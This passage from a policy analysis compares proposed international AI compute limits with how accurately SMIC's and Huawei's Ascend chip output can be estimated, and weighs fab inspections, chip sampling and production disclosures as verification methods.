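The strictest limits come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Countries would have to declare and monitor every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Two other proposals in the comparison, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, set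 looser limits on computing speed.

The table converts the speed limits into numbers of H100s, using the draft treaty's value of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for one H100. The last column gives the accuracy an outside estimate would need to reveal that much computing power on top of 1.5 million declared units, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate. The 90% range of today's estimate runs from about half the central value to almost twice it.

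| Proposal | Rule | H100-equivalents | Ascend units | Accuracy needed (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Prohibited above 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 | 170,000 | ±7% |
| Miotti and colleagues | Prohibited above 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 17,000 | ±0.7% |
| Aguirre | Licence above 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1,700 | ±0.07% |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence above 10¹⁷ | 100 | 170 | ±0.007% |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 16 H100s | 16 | 27 | ±0.001% |

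The smallest detectable excess, 1.4 million H100-equivalents, is 14 times the loosest limit in the table. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents could take less than three hours to reach the amount of computation at which their proposal bans training. At the same rate per chip, 1.4 million would take 12 minutes. They would reach 10²⁷ operations, the highest training limit in any of the eight proposals, in about eight days. In practice both would take longer, because so many chips are hard to use efficiently on one task.

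This comparison holds production estimates to a somewhat unfair standard, because the limits apply to clusters rather than to a year's output. A country can build a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents from a few dozen chips, and no estimate of a national industry could be that precise. But even the loosest limit is small compared with SMIC's capacity. At the defect density estimated for N+2, making 100,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend 950s in a year would take about 770 wafers per month, less than 4% of the lowest estimates of SMIC's advanced output.

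Other methods might detect a very large violation. Scher and Thiergart estimate the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 1.4 million would need 1.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. A violator could stay below that size by splitting the chips among at least 140 sites, but would then have to keep every site secret.

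### Finding a fab

The case for verifying chip production rests largely on how few factories can make advanced chips. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs. Scher and Thiergart write that fewer than 20 facilities worldwide make cutting-edge AI chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already conducts some 2,900 inspections a year across about 700 nuclear facilities, so visiting every relevant fab should be manageable.

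Building an advanced fab in secret would be very hard. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs can't produce frontier AI chips today because the fabs required are too large and complex to keep secret, and they expect this to remain true for some years. SMIC's history mostly supports their argument. Outsiders knew about its Shanghai plants, and reported on three plants for Huawei's AI chips before any of the three started production.

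Some of the reasoning about bottlenecks applies poorly to SMIC. Koopmanschap and Barten point to ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, TSMC's lead in advanced packaging and the three main producers of HBM. But SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips without EUV, and Huawei's 950PR probably doesn't use HBM. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could recognise today's AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM, which the 950PR would probably lack. Inspectors could still identify the chip by its specialised arithmetic circuits, but they would have to examine its design.

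A fab's location also reveals little about its output. Analysts know where SMIC's SN2 plant is, yet their wafer figures for its advanced lines differ by more than a factor of two.

Uncertainty about chip output can also undermine the search for hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owner. They think further tracing would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, and use that as a limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The method works well for Nvidia, whose sales are public, but if a foundry might have made 2.4 million extra chips, the starting total could be wrong by more than that limit.

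### Measuring what a fab makes

Baker separates three ways of making chips secretly, and each calls for different checks:

| Method of cheating | Checks that Baker proposes |
|---|---|
| Under-reporting the output of declared machines | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; tracking purchases of materials; monitoring everything that leaves the site |
| Running undeclared machines inside a declared fab | Searches for machines; comparing the building with its plans to find secret rooms; tracking purchases of equipment |
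| Building an undeclared fab | Satellites and other intelligence; monitoring suppliers' sales; short-notice inspections of suspect sites |

Under-reporting is probably the easiest of the three for SMIC, because it needs no new buildings or machines. The arguments that fabs are hard to hide don't apply to it.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on its output. A foundry could still hide a great deal of production below that limit. According to CSIS's sources, SMIC had enough lithography machines for about four times as many wafers as it was making at 7 nm.

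Continuous monitoring would give a count of the chips produced instead of a ceiling. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre, and would also monitor HBM production. Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the treaty's governing council could cap annual production so that no country built up enough capacity to break out quickly.

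Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible and estimate that they would take less than a year to set up. They have low confidence in such ratings and assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections.

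Arms control offers a partial precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Wafers are much easier to smuggle. Fabs usually move them in boxes of 25 that one person can carry, so the 770 wafers per month in the earlier example would fill about one box a day. Cameras and instruments inside the fab would therefore matter more than inspectors at the gate, but companies may object because this equipment could expose trade secrets.

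The payoff from a complete count would be large, because inspectors could then check registered chips by sampling. Baker gives a formula for the number of randomly chosen chips they would have to ask to see:

**chips to check = ln(1 − chance of detection) ÷ ln(1 − missing chips ÷ registered chips)**

If a country secretly moved 170,000 of 1.5 million registered chips, checking 20 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If it moved 17,000, inspectors would need to check about 200 for the same chance. But sampling would not reveal chips that the foundry had left off the register.

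### How far SMIC resembles a foundry under a treaty

Governments have better sources than newspapers and consultancies, so public estimates may understate what verification could achieve. The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and Baker finds that in three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran) the investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. An agency with an informant in SMIC's production department might not need to estimate output. A 30% chance of having such an informant would raise the chance of catching a 20% excess from 12% to 38%.

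The nuclear cases involved finding sites, though, and are little help in judging how well agencies can measure a known factory's output. Public estimates of Huawei's production already include some official information, such as the count of TSMC-made dies, and CSIS describes much of its material on Huawei and SMIC as previously private. The US Commerce Department may have kept a better estimate secret when it gave Congress its figure of 200,000 chips, but no public evidence shows that agencies measure SMIC's output more accurately than outsiders do.

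SMIC has also never declared its advanced output, so inspectors have had no specific statement to check. Detailed false statements are hard to keep consistent. Baker describes how Syria told the IAEA that some suspicious material was for shielding hospital radiation rooms, while shipping documents listed it as being for filtering acid. A foundry that under-reported its wafers would need matching lies about chemicals, electricity, masks and deliveries. This is a good reason to expect better results under an agreement, provided inspectors can get records from suppliers as well as the foundry.

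If inspectors verified declarations for a few years, outsiders could also compare their old estimates with the true output and correct for the errors those estimates shared. If the foundry later stopped cooperating, they could estimate its output from outside with more confidence, at least until its processes changed.

A treaty would also bring penalties, but these deter cheating only if detection is likely enough. With outside estimates alone, a 20% excess raises the yearly chance of an alarm by seven percentage points, from 5% to 12%. Even if every alarm led to punishment, a foundry that simply weighed gains against risks would be deterred only by a penalty about 14 times its gain from cheating. The penalty could be much smaller if inspectors inside the fab would catch the same excess most of the time.

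However, a violator would adapt, so SMIC's present behaviour may make detection look easier than it would be. Much of what outsiders know comes from phones in shops, published accounts and people in the industry willing to talk. A foundry hiding chips from inspectors could keep evidence of them out of all three sources. It could also switch wafers from phone chips to AI chips without buying new machines. Patel and colleagues calculate that if SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies per year.

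Better yields would be even harder to notice. Raising the yield from 20% to 40% doubles the number of working dies from the same wafers, so a foundry could report every wafer truthfully and still conceal half its output. It could also use dies made before the agreement began, which inspectors would miss even if they counted every new wafer perfectly. One million stored dies would be enough for about 400,000 910Cs, or 320,000 H100-equivalents.

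The comparison with SMIC therefore understates how well an agreement could detect undeclared production if inspectors can enter the fab, and probably overstates it if the agreement relies on watching from outside.

### Which disclosure would help most

If negotiators did not get full access, they would have to decide which figure to ask for first. In the combined calculation, most of the variance came from the number of Ascend wafers, less than a third from die yield and almost none from packaging yield. The table shows how knowing each figure exactly would change the test, assuming 1.5 million declared units, a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection.

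| What inspectors know exactly | Smallest detectable output ÷ declared output | Undeclared units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 2.6 | 2.4 million | 1.4 million |
| Packaging yield | 2.6 | 2.4 million | 1.4 million |
| Die yield | 2.2 | 1.9 million | 1.1 million |
| Ascend wafers | 1.7 | 1.1 million | 640,000 |
| Ascend wafers and die yield | 1.16 | 240,000 | 140,000 |

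Wafer counts by product are the most useful single disclosure, because they cut the smallest detectable excess by more than half. Disclosing only die yield cuts it by less than a quarter. Disclosing both cuts it by 90%, to 140,000 H100-equivalents, which is still above the loosest limit in the proposed agreements.

The wafer count has to be broken down by product, because if SMIC disclosed only its total number of 7 nm-class wafers, outsiders would still have to guess how many went to Ascend. Assuming that the total and the allocation contribute equally to the uncertainty about Ascend wafers, disclosing only the total would lower the smallest detectable output to just 2.2 times the declared amount, about the same as disclosing the yield.

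These gains depend on inspectors being able to check the figures. A cheating foundry would leave its secret wafers out of a written declaration, so the wafer count would have to come from instruments on the production line or from records that the foundry can't easily alter.

Yield is easier to check in a short visit. Inspectors could pick 20 finished Ascend wafers at random and test all 1,600 dies. At a true yield of 30%, the standard error would be about one percentage point, or somewhat more if quality varies between wafers. The foundry might try to steer inspectors towards bad wafers or set unusually strict tests, since a low official yield would let it hide working dies. Inspectors would also need to count dies that work with some cores switched off.

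If inspectors could enter the packaging plants as well, they could count finished units directly and check the count against the wafer figures. Every working die that leaves the fab should end up in a finished unit, in declared storage or among the recorded packaging failures. If the fab sent out 3 million working dies and inspectors could account for only 2.8 million, they would know to look for the other 200,000. A gap that size is far too small to show up in any estimate made from outside.
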